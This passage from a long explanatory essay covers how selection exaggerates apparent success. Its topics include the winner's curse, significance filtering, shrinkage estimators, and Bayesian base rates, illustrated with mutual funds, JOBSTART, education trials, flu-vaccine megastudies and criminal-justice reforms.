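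With the closed funds included, researchers can ask whether the winners had skill, measured as alpha, the return a fund earns beyond that of a passive investment with similar risks. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (2010) studied about 3,000 US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, so that every fund had an alpha of zero in the altered data. They then created 10,000 alternative histories by drawing months at random, using the same months for every fund so that funds still rose and fell together. They compared the best real funds with the best funds in these histories, where funds differed only by luck. Few real funds showed enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the funds' expenses back, they found some skill among the best performers and some incompetence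 among the worst.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses. A significant share were skilled before 1996, but almost none by 2006. The 75% may be too high, because a slightly skilled fund is hard to distinguish from an average one when returns are noisy.

Another check is whether past winners keep winning. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2024) found that top-performing hedge funds continued to do well in recent data, even when the funds were chosen using only information investors had at the time. But the effect was much weaker than in earlier studies, and it appeared with only one of the methods they used to measure past performance. They link the decline to size, because superior funds earn lower returns when they manage more money. A record due entirely to skill could therefore be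 a poor guide to what a new investor will earn.

### Why the top performers may not be the most able

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the very best performers can be less able than those just below them. Studying only the most extreme successes therefore may not solve the problem.

The most successful firms can have less skill on average than moderately successful ones when luck matters more in some firms than in others. Suppose skill varies among firms with a standard deviation of 1 point. Luck has a standard deviation of half a point in the 90% of firms whose businesses are steady, and 3 points in the 10% whose businesses are volatile. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, a firm that performs 2 points above average is probably steady, and its expected skill is about 1.4 points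 above average. A firm that performs 5 points above average is almost certainly volatile, because luck in steady firms is hardly ever large enough to produce such a result, and its expected skill is only about 0.5 points above average.

A similar effect can occur when early success makes later success more likely, since a lucky start may carry an average performer to the top. Liu later found a pattern of this kind in company growth, where firms growing by more than 34% a year had lower expected growth the next year than those growing by 32% to 34%.

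Better performance can indicate lower expected skill, but only under some conditions. If luck matters equally in every case, and skill and luck are both normally distributed, better performance always indicates greater expected skill, though the difference in skill is smaller than the results suggest. An observer therefore needs to know how much results vary in a field before deciding whether to admire its top performer.

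### What studies of success can still show

People who study successes can reasonably reply that they are looking for ideas, and that successes are a good place to find them. A single success can also show that something is possible. If one firm thrives without a head office, then a head office isn't essential to thriving, even if many other firms without one have failed.

Successes are much weaker support for advice. Raynor and Ahmed later wrote a book about 344 exceptional companies picked from a database of more than 25,000. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013), more than five years of research revealed no consistent pattern in how these companies behaved, and the authors then changed their approach. The book offers three rules, but rules found after such a long search are hypotheses that need testing on companies that weren't part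 of it.

Henderson and Raynor suggest reading success studies as fables. The tale of the tortoise and the hare may encourage persistence, but it isn't evidence that slow runners usually beat fast ones.

### What record of failures would make it evidence

A researcher needs to know at least how many cases started with the practice and how many started without it. In the example of the thousand firms, bold firms were 50% of the starters and 80% of the stars, while cautious firms were 50% of the starters and 20% of the stars. Bold firms were therefore (80/50) ÷ (20/50) = 4 times as likely to become stars. This calculation doesn't require knowing what happened to the other firms. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Most unsuccessful ones do too, so the same calculation gives a ratio close to 1.

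That ratio doesn't show the cost of failure. To measure it, the researcher has to follow every case on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, as Elton, Gruber and Blake did. The researcher should also record why each case left, because leaving isn't always failure. Of the ten firms that stood out most in Polson and Scott's analysis, at least four disappeared because another company bought them.

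Researchers should also record what each firm did at the time, not reconstruct it from later interviews. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't. Baron and Hershey found much the same habit in their students, and it can make two firms that behaved identically look different in the data.

Even a good list will be missing some outcomes, but the researcher can calculate how much they could change the success rate. Suppose 100 schools bought the reading programme and the publisher has results for only 40, of which 30 improved. The success rate among those 40 is 75%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 60 improved, to 90%, if all of them did, so the publisher has learnt very little. If the publisher had results for 90 schools, of which 60 improved, the true rate would have to be between 60% and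 70%.

Even a complete record leaves the problem of confounding, since bold firms may also have had richer founders or entered newer industries.

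## How much does picking the best result exaggerate its effect?

An evaluator will usually overestimate the effect of the intervention that did best, even with a complete record of successes and failures and flawless randomised trials. An estimate chosen because it was high tends to exceed the true value, since some of the winner's lead is luck. This form of regression to the mean is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

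### Twenty useless programmes

Suppose a ministry runs twenty randomised trials, each of a different reading programme, and none of the programmes has any effect. Every estimate is then pure random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error s, the probability that all twenty fall below some value x is

P(best < x) = Φ(x/s)²⁰

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Under this distribution, the largest of the twenty errors averages 1.87s. If s is 3 points on a reading test, the ministry should expect its best programme to appear to raise scores by 5.6 points.

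The bias comes from looking only at the largest estimate, since each trial's estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias is proportional to the noise, so quadrupling the size of every trial halves it. It also grows with the number of interventions, but more and more slowly.

| Interventions tried | Expected estimate for the best, if none works |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 20 | 1.87s |
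| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

Real programmes usually differ in how well they work. Suppose their true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and let c be the multiplier from the table (1.87 for twenty programmes). Then, on average,

estimate for the best = c√(τ² + s²)

true effect of the programme chosen = cτ²/√(τ² + s²)

exaggeration = cs²/√(τ² + s²)

If τ and s are both 3 points, the best of twenty programmes appears to raise scores by 7.9 points but actually raises them by 4.0. If τ is 9 points and s is still 3, the best appears to add 17.7 points and actually adds 15.9, because the programmes differ so much that luck rarely determines which comes first.

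The ministry was right to test twenty programmes, because one picked at random would have had an expected effect of zero, while the winner is worth 4.0 points on average even in the noisier case. Planning for 7.9 would be a mistake, though. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) points out that large samples don't remove the problem by themselves. It depends on how far apart the best interventions are compared with the random error, and two nearly equal programmes can be hard to separate even in a huge trial.

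### The significance filter

Selecting only estimates that pass a threshold also exaggerates the effect, even when only one programme is tested. Suppose a programme truly raises scores by 3 points and the trial's standard error is also 3. By the usual standard, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 5.9 points, nearly twice the true effect. About 17% of such trials would produce an estimate that high, and those estimates would average 7.5 points. People who read only about the significant results would therefore think, on average, that the programme is two and a half times as effective as it is.

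A trial's power is its probability of producing a significant result, given the true effect. With about eight times as many pupils, the standard error would fall to 1.07 points, the power would rise to 80%, and the significant estimates would average 3.4 points. Keeping only significant results therefore exaggerates the effect most when trials are too small to detect it reliably.

Such trials are common in medicine. *Lifting the Winner's Curse* (van Zwet, 2022) estimated from 45,955 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews that the median trial had only 14% power to detect its treatment's true effect. Trial designers usually aim for 80% or 90% power, but they calculate it for an effect they consider plausible or clinically important, and the true effect is often smaller.

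Nobody knows the true effect in any one of these trials, but we can work out how the true effects are distributed across them. Dividing each estimate by its standard error puts all the results on a scale where random error has a variance of 1. Any variance above 1 must come from real differences between treatments.

### JOBSTART and the San Jose result

JOBSTART was a randomised trial of help for American high-school dropouts, carried out at thirteen sites between 1985 and 1988. It offered basic education, job training, support services and help with finding work. At twelve sites the effects on earnings were small and not statistically significant. The exception was the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, where the treatment group earned over $6,500 more per person than the control group in the third and fourth years. (MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social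 programs* (2024) gives this as an annual gain, but it is the total for the two years.)

The San Jose centre had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers from ethnic minorities. In 1992 the US Department of Labor began an evaluation of the San Jose model at twelve other sites, which recruited participants from 1995 to 1999. The estimated effect on earnings at these sites over the same two years was a loss of $1,135 (standard error about $1,315). Only four of the sites had followed the model closely, but these four did no better, with an estimated loss of $1,556 (standard error about $2,607).

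This looks like a clear case of the winner's curse. Andrews and colleagues simulated trials with JOBSTART's standard errors to see how much exaggeration to expect. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the highest of the thirteen site estimates would typically be more than $2,750 too high. With a more realistic spread of true effects, it would typically be nearly $2,000 too high, and it would exceed that site's true effect in almost 90% of trials.

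Those figures are averages across many possible trials. To correct the estimate from the trial that took place, Andrews and colleagues use the fact that a site wins only if its estimate is above the runner-up's. They take the bell curve of possible estimates for the winning site and cut off everything below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true effect that would put half of the remaining curve above the observed result.

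The gap between first and second place therefore determines the size of the correction. Suppose the winner's estimate is 3 standard errors above zero. If the runner-up is at 0, the correction is negligible. If the runner-up is at 2, the corrected estimate is 2.7, and if the runner-up is at 2.8, the corrected estimate is −0.3. Near-ties make the corrected estimate very imprecise, so Andrews and colleagues usually recommend a hybrid method that also rules out true effects implausibly far from the original estimate.

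San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting its estimate for selection changes it by at most $3. After the correction, the forecasts for the replication contain only positive effects, both for all twelve sites and for the four that followed the model closely. Selection alone is therefore a poor explanation for the replication's disappointing results.

One weakness of this analysis is that the original report gave no standard errors for individual sites, and the data are no longer available. Andrews and colleagues had to infer the standard errors from other results, and put San Jose's at about $1,500. They calculate that the errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large for the two studies to be compatible. But with errors that large, the San Jose result would not have been significant at the 1% level, and the original report says it was.

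A more likely explanation is that the effect was local. The San Jose centre had close ties with nearby employers and trained people for jobs that were in demand there. By the time of the replication, the labour market was also stronger and other training was easier to find, so people in the control groups may have needed the programme less.

The same correction makes more difference in another of their examples, choosing neighbourhoods for families with housing vouchers. Across the 50 largest US commuting zones, the raw estimates imply that low-income children who grow up in the selected neighbourhoods will rank 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income than those in the average neighbourhood where such families live. The hybrid method reduces this to 10.27 points, still a large gain.

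### Promising education trials

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds randomised trials in English schools, first tests interventions in fairly small trials under good conditions. It then often runs larger trials of the interventions that looked promising. These later trials should usually find smaller effects.

*Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (Sims, Anders and colleagues, 2022) estimated the exaggeration for 22 trials that the foundation had called promising. For each trial, the researchers assumed a true effect based on outside evidence and simulated many repetitions with the trial's actual standard error. They kept the repetitions with a p-value below 0.11 and compared the average estimate with the assumed true effect. The foundation has no official cut-off, but the researchers used 0.11 because interventions with p-values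 below it were much more likely to get a second trial.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed effects, and Sims and colleagues tried three sources for them.

| Source of the assumed true effect | Average exaggeration | Chance that the true effect has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of similar interventions (8 of the 22 trials) | 1.52 times | 1% |
| Median effects in 750 education trials, by subject and grade | 3.08 times | 7% |
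| US government-funded trials, published whatever the result | 5.55 times | 16% |

The lowest estimate, an exaggeration of 52%, may be too low because it relies on studies of similar interventions, which may overstate their effects since journals prefer to publish successes. Sims and colleagues consider the government-funded trials the most reasonable benchmark. The weakness of the method is that it will always produce a large estimate of exaggeration if the assumed true effects are far smaller than a trial could reliably detect.

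Van Zwet's approach avoids this by estimating the spread of true effects from the results themselves. The foundation's trials suit this approach because the foundation publishes all of them, including the failures. Applied to the 106 randomised trials the foundation had published by March 2021, the approach implies that a barely significant result is about two and a half times too large and has about a 16% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

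When an intervention does worse in a larger trial, education researchers usually blame schools for not delivering it properly. Sims and colleagues point out that the estimated effect would tend to shrink even if every school delivered it perfectly. Selection and poor delivery can both contribute, but JOBSTART shows that neither has to be the main reason.

Inflated estimates also affect the design of later trials. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, Gelman (2023) writes that researchers who expect effects as large as the published ones design trials that they think have 80% power, when the actual power may be nearer 6%. The few significant results from those trials are then even more exaggerated. He adds that careful researchers have trouble competing with colleagues who report inflated effects, and that observational studies also exaggerate effects whenever people select results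 for being large or significant.

### A megastudy compared with coin-flipping

A megastudy tests many interventions at once against a shared control group. In one such study, two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, sent patients one of 19 sets of text messages encouraging them to get a flu vaccine. Each group had about 2,365 patients, and 42% of the control group got vaccinated. The messages raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the best set raised it by 4.6, so it seemed more than twice as good as a typical one.

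*Making megastudies more effective* (Bowen, Green and Simmons, 2022) compares this with a simulation in which all the messages were equally good. In the simulation, 19 people each flipped a coin 2,365 times with a 44.1% chance of heads, while a control person flipped a coin with a 42% chance. Over 1,000 simulations, the best of the 19 appeared to beat the control by an average of 4.0 points, although the true advantage was always 2.1. The formula for the best of many gives the same answer. The standard error of each group's vaccination rate is about 1.02 points and the multiplier for 19 groups is 1.84, so the best should appear to gain 2.1 + 1.84 × 1.02 = 4.0 points.

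Luck could therefore account for most of the best message's lead. The messages may still differ in how well they work, since a trial of this size could easily miss differences of half a point. The average gain of 2.1 points is a much more reliable finding, because nobody selected it for being high.

### Shrinkage and a change of rank

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate toward the average of similar estimates, by more when it is noisier. If similar interventions have an average effect of zero,

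shrunken estimate = estimate × τ²/(τ² + s²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects and s² is the error variance, the square of the standard error. If the average isn't zero, the formula applies to the distance from the average. (The empirical Bayes method for road sites works in the same way.)

The evaluator can estimate τ² from a set of trials by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the estimates. If the variance of the estimates is 25 and the average error variance is 16, τ² is about 9. Suppose two programmes in this set have the following results.

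| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 9 points | 6 points |
| Standard error | 6 points | 3 points |
| Multiplier | 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 | 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5 |
| Shrunken estimate | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |

Programme A has the higher raw estimate, but under these assumptions programme B has about a 64% chance of being the better programme. The evidence for B is still weak. The order can change only because the standard errors differ. If they were equal, both programmes would have the same multiplier.

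In the foundation's trials, too, a reading course called Butterfly Phonics had a larger estimated effect than a graduate coaching programme, but its estimate was much less precise. After shrinkage, the coaching programme's estimate is larger, at 0.30 standard deviations against 0.19 for Butterfly Phonics.

In the Penn and Geisinger study, the shrinkage method that best predicted held-back data pulled the vaccination rates 85% of the way toward their average, which cut the best message's gain from 4.6 points to about 2.5. Bowen and colleagues found much less shrinkage in a larger megastudy of 22 sets of messages to 680,000 Walmart customers, where the best method shrank the estimates by only 7%. Ten of the eleven most successful sets were spread over several days, compared with one of the eleven least successful, and repeated reminders probably do work better. But when Bowen and colleagues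 looked at only the eleven sets spread over several days, the estimates shrank by 72% to 100%, so a sample of more than 300,000 people was still too small to show which of these sets was best.

### Choosing a winner and forecasting its value

Companies that run thousands of online experiments regularly face the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Valuing Winners* that the right correction depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose a company tests several versions of a web page and adopts the one with the highest estimated value, which is 12. That version's true value is 9, while the best version's true value is 10. The estimate is 3 higher than the true value of the chosen version and 2 higher than that of the best version. The difference of 1 is the company's regret, the value it loses by choosing the wrong version.

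Correcting the estimate from 12 to 9 would give a perfect forecast, but the company would still have the wrong page. Regret depends only on which version the company picks. When all versions have been tested equally precisely, the raw estimates are a good basis for that choice, and they performed best in Berman and colleagues' simulations. Using half the data to pick the winner and the other half to measure it removes the bias but makes the choice worse. In Andrews and colleagues' simulations of JOBSTART, the site chosen this way had a true effect about a quarter smaller than the site chosen using all the data.

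The forecast does affect the choice when adopting the winner costs money. If switching to a new page costs 2 and the page appears to gain 3 but really gains 1, the company needs the correction to avoid losing money. But corrections make estimates noisier, so a company that insists on strong evidence of improvement may reject a page that was worth adopting.

In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the best method depended on the purpose. They recommend cross-fitting for forecasting the chosen version's value when the versions are equal or slightly different. Cross-fitting splits the data in half, uses each half to choose a version and the other half to estimate that version's value, then averages the two estimates. When the difference between versions was large (0.8 standard deviations of the outcome), the uncorrected estimate was best.

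The best way to split participants in an experiment also depends on its purpose. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025) show in *MUSE* that choosing between two treatments calls for a fairly even split, while measuring the winner's effect precisely calls for more participants in the better treatment.

### Does shrinkage depend too much on its assumptions?

Shrinkage is correct on average if the assumed distribution of true effects is right. An evaluator then needs no further correction for having picked the winner, because the formula already estimates the average true effect of interventions with that result and standard error. But if the assumption is wrong, the correction can be wrong too. When Andrews and colleagues tested a method that assumed a bell curve on simulated neighbourhood data, its 95% intervals contained the true value anywhere from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

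The most worrying case is an intervention that works far better than the rest. Under a bell curve, such breakthroughs are almost impossible, so the formula treats most of a breakthrough's effect as luck. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction when extreme effects were common enough.

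Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, reply with a method that shrinks extreme estimates proportionally less. If the true effects and the errors both have a variance of 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. Their method turns 2 into 1.1 and 10 into 9.6. They tested it on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated with new participants. On average, ordinary shrinkage predicted the second result with 12% less error than the raw estimates did, and the new method with 21% less. These results are encouraging, but they come from one company testing its own method, and experiments elsewhere may have a different mix of effects.

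Mudd and colleagues also point out that even a correct distribution isn't enough if a team tests one change several times and reports only the experiments that passed. The evaluator then has to adjust for the missing experiments as well.

An evaluator who takes the raw estimate as a forecast is still making an assumption about how effects are distributed. The formula gives the raw estimate when τ is infinite, which treats enormous effects as being as plausible as small ones. The spread of results from twenty trials of similar programmes usually supports a better assumption. If there are only three or four trials, the estimate of τ is very noisy, and the evaluator should try several values to see whether the decision changes.

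The choice of comparison group is harder to settle with data. Van Zwet notes that using the Cochrane trials to shrink a new result treats the new trial as typical of that collection and ignores everything that distinguishes it. The result for a drug with a well-understood mechanism may need less shrinkage than the average Cochrane result, but developers will nearly always believe this about their own drug, whether or not it is true.

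## How far should one success raise confidence?

Shrinkage estimates how large an effect is likely to be, but people with a single good result often ask the simpler question of whether the intervention works at all. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it does by combining the base rate (the share of comparable interventions that work) with the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the result is if the intervention works than if it does not).

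### Bayes' rule and the ten schools

The rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9.

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In the district's original trial, eight of ten schools improved, and each school had an even chance of improving without the programme. Suppose 10% of such programmes work, a working programme raises each school's chance of improving to 80%, and a programme passes the trial if at least eight schools improve. A working programme passes 67.8% of the time and a useless one 5.47% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 12.4. After a pass, the odds that the programme works rise from 1/9 to 12.4/9, or about 1.38, a probability of 58%.

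Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 programmes, 100 work and about 68 of those pass. The other 900 are useless and about 49 of them pass. So about 68 of the 117 programmes that pass really work.

A second independent success would multiply the odds by 12.4 again and raise confidence to about 94%. But a second good year in the same schools, with the same reading assistants, would not be independent, because whatever else helped the schools the first time may still be helping.

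The base rate matters as much as the result. One pass would raise the probability that the programme works to 11% if only 1% of such programmes worked, and to 93% if half of them did. The assumed size of the effect matters too. If a working programme raised each school's chance of improving only to 60%, the likelihood ratio would be about 3 and the probability that the programme works would reach 25%.

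Someone who knows exactly how many schools improved can judge the odds more precisely than someone who knows only that at least eight did. Each school that improves multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| Schools that improved | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 8 | 6.9 | 43% |
| 9 | 27 | 75% |
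| 10 | 110 | 92% |

The district knows that exactly eight improved, so it should raise its confidence only to 43%. The 58% figure is right for someone who hears only that the programme passed, which is all most people hear about a success.

### Twenty programmes or twenty tries

If a ministry tries twenty different programmes once each and announces those that passed, the 58% still holds for each one announced. Testing twenty programmes produces more false successes than testing one, but it increases true successes in the same proportion.

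Now suppose a publisher tries one programme twenty times and reports only the best try. A working programme is almost certain to pass at least once, and a useless one does so with probability 1 − 0.9453²⁰, or about 68%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and belief that the programme works rises only from 10% to 14%. The reader sees the same result in both cases, and so needs to know what the other nineteen trials tested.

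This difference underlies a long dispute among statisticians. In 1994, Philip Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian's beliefs already account for all the data, so they should be the same whether someone chose a treatment in advance or picked it because it did best. Standard methods, however, require a correction for picking the best. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains when Dawid's argument holds. A laboratory that measures ten treatments 20 times each and reports the best one needs no correction, provided it already knows how effects are distributed among such treatments. But even a Bayesian needs a correction after measuring one treatment 200 times, splitting the measurements into ten random groups and reporting the highest group average.

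The weak point is the assumption that the distribution is known. According to Senn, someone who can state it exactly is like someone who has already seen thousands of treatments, so they learn almost nothing from nine more. Senn's earlier paper, *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), allowed for treatments that belong to a class whose average effect is uncertain. In that case, the results for the other treatments affect the estimate for the best one.

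The same thing happens with the reading programmes. Suppose the ministry thinks it equally likely that programmes of this kind never work and that 20% of them do. The base rate is still 10% on average, and a single pass still raises belief to 58%. But if the ministry learns that the other nineteen programmes all failed, its belief in the one that passed drops to about 14%. If four of the others passed as well, it rises to about 74%. (The match with the publisher's 14% is a coincidence.)

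*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows how much the type of selection can matter. In its example, students' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exam scores equal ability plus random error with the same mean and standard deviation, and students need a score above 0 to enter college. A college professor who sees a student with a score of 1 should estimate her ability at 0.5. But if students who failed kept resitting the exam until they passed, and a teacher saw only their passing scores, the teacher should estimate the ability of a student with the same score at only about 0.10.

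Yekutieli also tested what happens when the analyst doesn't know the distribution of effects and treats every effect size as equally plausible. He simulated 100,000 effects, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most extreme estimates. The 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected effects when he used the correct distribution, but for only 65.4% when he treated all effect sizes as equally plausible. This supports both sides to some extent, since a Bayesian needed no correction with the right distribution but a large one without it. Dawid himself later commented under Senn's 2013 article that selection can enormously increase the influence of the assumed distribution.

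Because people often can't tell which kind of selection took place, Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, suggest always making the correction. This rule is cautious, but a professor who followed it would underrate nearly all of his students.

### Where do base rates come from?

The 10% in the example was an assumption. In practice, evaluators can look at past trials, ask experts or run a small pilot. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) criticize all three approaches in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*. Published trials are disproportionately successes, experts have read the same trials, and pilots are too noisy. Suppose 94 of 100 treated patients survive in a pilot, compared with 90 of 100 untreated patients. The estimated gain is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss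 of 4 points to a gain of 12. If the true gain is 1 point, a team that plans its main trial around the pilot's estimate will need 16 times as many patients as planned.

Their alternative is to start with the effect when everything goes as intended and then reduce it. If a programme adds 8 points to the score of a pupil who responds well, the average among pupils it reaches might be about 4. If it reaches only half of the pupils, the overall average is about 2. For marketing, they suppose that 90% of people ignore the message, so they reduce the effect to a twentieth. These fractions are rules of thumb, and they estimate an average effect, not the share of programmes that work. But an evaluator who uses them has to explain why a new programme should be an exception.

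A base rate also depends on the comparison group. The 96 tutoring trials that J-PAL cites suggest a high base rate for tutoring, while all education trials together would suggest a lower one. A narrower group resembles the new programme more closely but contains fewer trials. Senn (2012) points out in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that estimating the full distribution of drug effects would take dozens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of known true effects.

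### Stevenson's review of criminal-justice trials

In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), Stevenson argues that few small reforms in criminal justice have lasting effects. Part of her evidence is a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh. They found 122 randomised trials from the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The trials covered interventions such as counselling, boot camps, job training and intensive probation. Only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant effect in the desired direction. In 77 (63%), the estimate was in that direction, whether or not it was significant.

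The 24% pass rate can differ from the base rate of useful interventions, because some useless interventions pass by luck and some useful ones fail. If none of the 122 interventions worked, about three would have passed. Getting 29 successes by chance alone would have taken more than 1,100 trials, so unless researchers hid or massaged a great many failures, some of the interventions worked. The 24% pass rate implies that about 27% of them worked if the trials had 80% power, or about 57% if the trials had 40% power.

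Stevenson concedes that some of the trials were probably too small, but argues that even with 40% power, at least 40% of them should have succeeded if the interventions generally had a worthwhile effect. This is a good argument against the view that most of the interventions work, but a much weaker one against the view that about half do. Unpublished failures would lower all of these estimates. Stevenson also reports that when others tried to repeat successes in new places, most of them faded.

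Stevenson concludes from this record that stabilising forces usually push people back to the path they were on. A job-training course, for instance, does not change whatever made jobs hard to find. She thinks cascades, in which a small push starts a chain of lasting improvements, are rare. This contradicts what she calls the engineer's view, held by many reformers, that researchers can use trials to find what changes society and then apply it elsewhere. She exempts medicine, and also direct effects such as food relieving hunger, which nobody needs a trial to demonstrate. The record also does not show that sweeping reforms fail, because researchers can seldom randomise them.

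Several critics accept the pattern Stevenson describes but not her conclusion. Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* objects that she sets an impossible standard, since a 5% or 10% improvement is worth having and small gains can accumulate. It cites hot-spot policing, street lighting and summer jobs for teenagers. Stevenson also reports that hot-spot policing reduces crime slightly and that several trials of summer jobs found less involvement with the criminal justice system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as working. The base rate of success may be several times as high if success means reducing crime somewhat than if it means changing the course of people's lives.

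Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that the 2006 survey is old and that newsletters from a policy group list dozens of more recent trials with good results. But a list of successes can't give a base rate without the number of failed trials. It also argues, more persuasively, that many agencies lack the staff to deliver a good programme properly. An agency with those staff problems should still expect the lower success rate, though.

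Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, asks how many policies would have to work for the engineer's view to be true. The trials are strong evidence against that view if its supporters expect half of all policies to have large, lasting effects, but not if they expect 1%, since they would then predict a long run of disappointing results. Without an answer, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for Stevenson's broader claim. Pyle also notes that ethics, cost and politics limit which policies researchers can randomise, so the base rate among tested policies may not apply to the rest.

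### Post-study probability

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis applied the same reasoning to whole fields of research. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, did so for experiments in economics and called the result the post-study probability. This is the probability that a claim is true after a statistically significant result:

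post-study probability = (power × base rate) / [power × base rate + α × (1 − base rate)]

Here α is the probability that a useless intervention produces a significant result, usually set at 5%. Ioannidis wrote the formula with R, the odds before the study, instead of the base rate. With a power of 67.8%, an α of 5.47% and a base rate of 10%, the formula gives the 58% from the ten schools.

If 10% of tested effects are real and a trial meets the usual targets of 80% power and a 5% α, a significant result has a 64% probability of reflecting a real effect. With 14% power, which van Zwet estimated for the median Cochrane trial, that probability is 24%. An underpowered trial usually misses real effects, and its successes are also less believable.

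The formula can also allow for bias. Suppose researchers report success in 20% of the trials that would otherwise have been negative. A useless intervention then appears to succeed 24% of the time instead of 5%, and the post-study probability falls from 64% to 28%. Competition between teams has a similar effect. If ten teams test the same claim and readers learn only that one of them succeeded, the probability is 22%. As with the publisher's twenty tries, more attempts make a chance success more likely.

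The claim in Ioannidis's title, that most published research findings are false, depends on such inputs. In a field that runs large trials of likely ideas and publishes all of them, most significant findings would be true. The formula also treats every significant result as equally strong. A barely significant result deserves less confidence than the formula gives it, and an overwhelming one deserves more, just as ten improved schools justify more confidence than eight.

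### When is a little evidence enough?

Sometimes a few cases are convincing without a control group. Glasziou and colleagues (2007) argue in *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* that this happens when the effect is very large compared with the normal variation in the condition. Their examples include insulin for diabetes and the "mother's kiss", in which a parent blows into a child's mouth to dislodge an object stuck in the nose. They suggest that if a treatment changes the rate of an outcome more than tenfold, confounding is unlikely to explain the whole change.

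A single success is convincing when the problem was stable before the treatment and resolved quickly after it. Suppose a bead in a child's nose would otherwise fall out at some random minute in the next week. The chance that it falls out in the minute after the kiss is 1 in 10,080. If a technique that works does so half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 5,000, and one success raises the probability that the technique works from 1% to 98%. A cold that clears up three days after a pill is much weaker evidence, because colds often clear up in three days anyway.

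Very large estimates are less reassuring when they come from small trials. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, searched the Cochrane database for treatments that appeared to multiply or divide the odds of an outcome by at least five. In a sample of treatments whose first published trial had such an effect, the effect shrank in 90% of cases once they included other trials. The median odds ratio fell from about 12 to about 4. These first trials were mostly small, with a median of 18 events, such as deaths or recoveries.

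The two findings are compatible. Glasziou and colleagues require an effect to be large relative to the noise, and an odds ratio of 12 from 18 events can be mostly noise. An odds ratio of 4 is still a large effect, so many of these treatments probably worked, though less well than it first seemed.

A dramatic result rules out luck more easily than it rules out error. Suppose one trial in ten has a hidden flaw that makes any programme pass, such as a test that the pupils had already seen. A useless programme then passes at least 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass can't exceed 10, however high the pass mark. If 10% of programmes work, one pass can raise the probability that this programme works to no more than 53%. A bigger trial with the same flaw would not help, but a trial run by different people with a different test might.

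### Does a plausible mechanism help?

A mechanism is the chain of steps by which an intervention produces its effect. Philosophers at the University of Kent promote a theory called Evidential Pluralism, which holds that establishing that one thing causes another normally requires establishing both that they are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. They argue that evidence of mechanisms is especially useful for judging whether an intervention that worked in a trial will work elsewhere. The reading programme, for example, worked only in schools with a librarian, and an evaluator who knew what the librarian contributed could have predicted where it would fail.

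The usual objection is that after almost any success, people can invent a plausible mechanism, as the flight instructors did when they credited their scoldings. Suppose 95% of working programmes and 80% of useless ones come with a convincing story. The likelihood ratio for having a story is then about 1.2, which raises the probability that a programme works from a base rate of 10% to only 12%.

Under Project HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii, courts responded to each violation, such as a failed drug test, with an immediate but short spell in jail. Behavioural economists had argued that people respond more to small, immediate penalties than to large, distant ones, and a randomised trial found large reductions in drug use and time in jail. Stevenson reports that the theory made the result look widely applicable, and officials adopted the approach in at least 160 places. Trials at five other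 sites then detected no improvement over ordinary probation.

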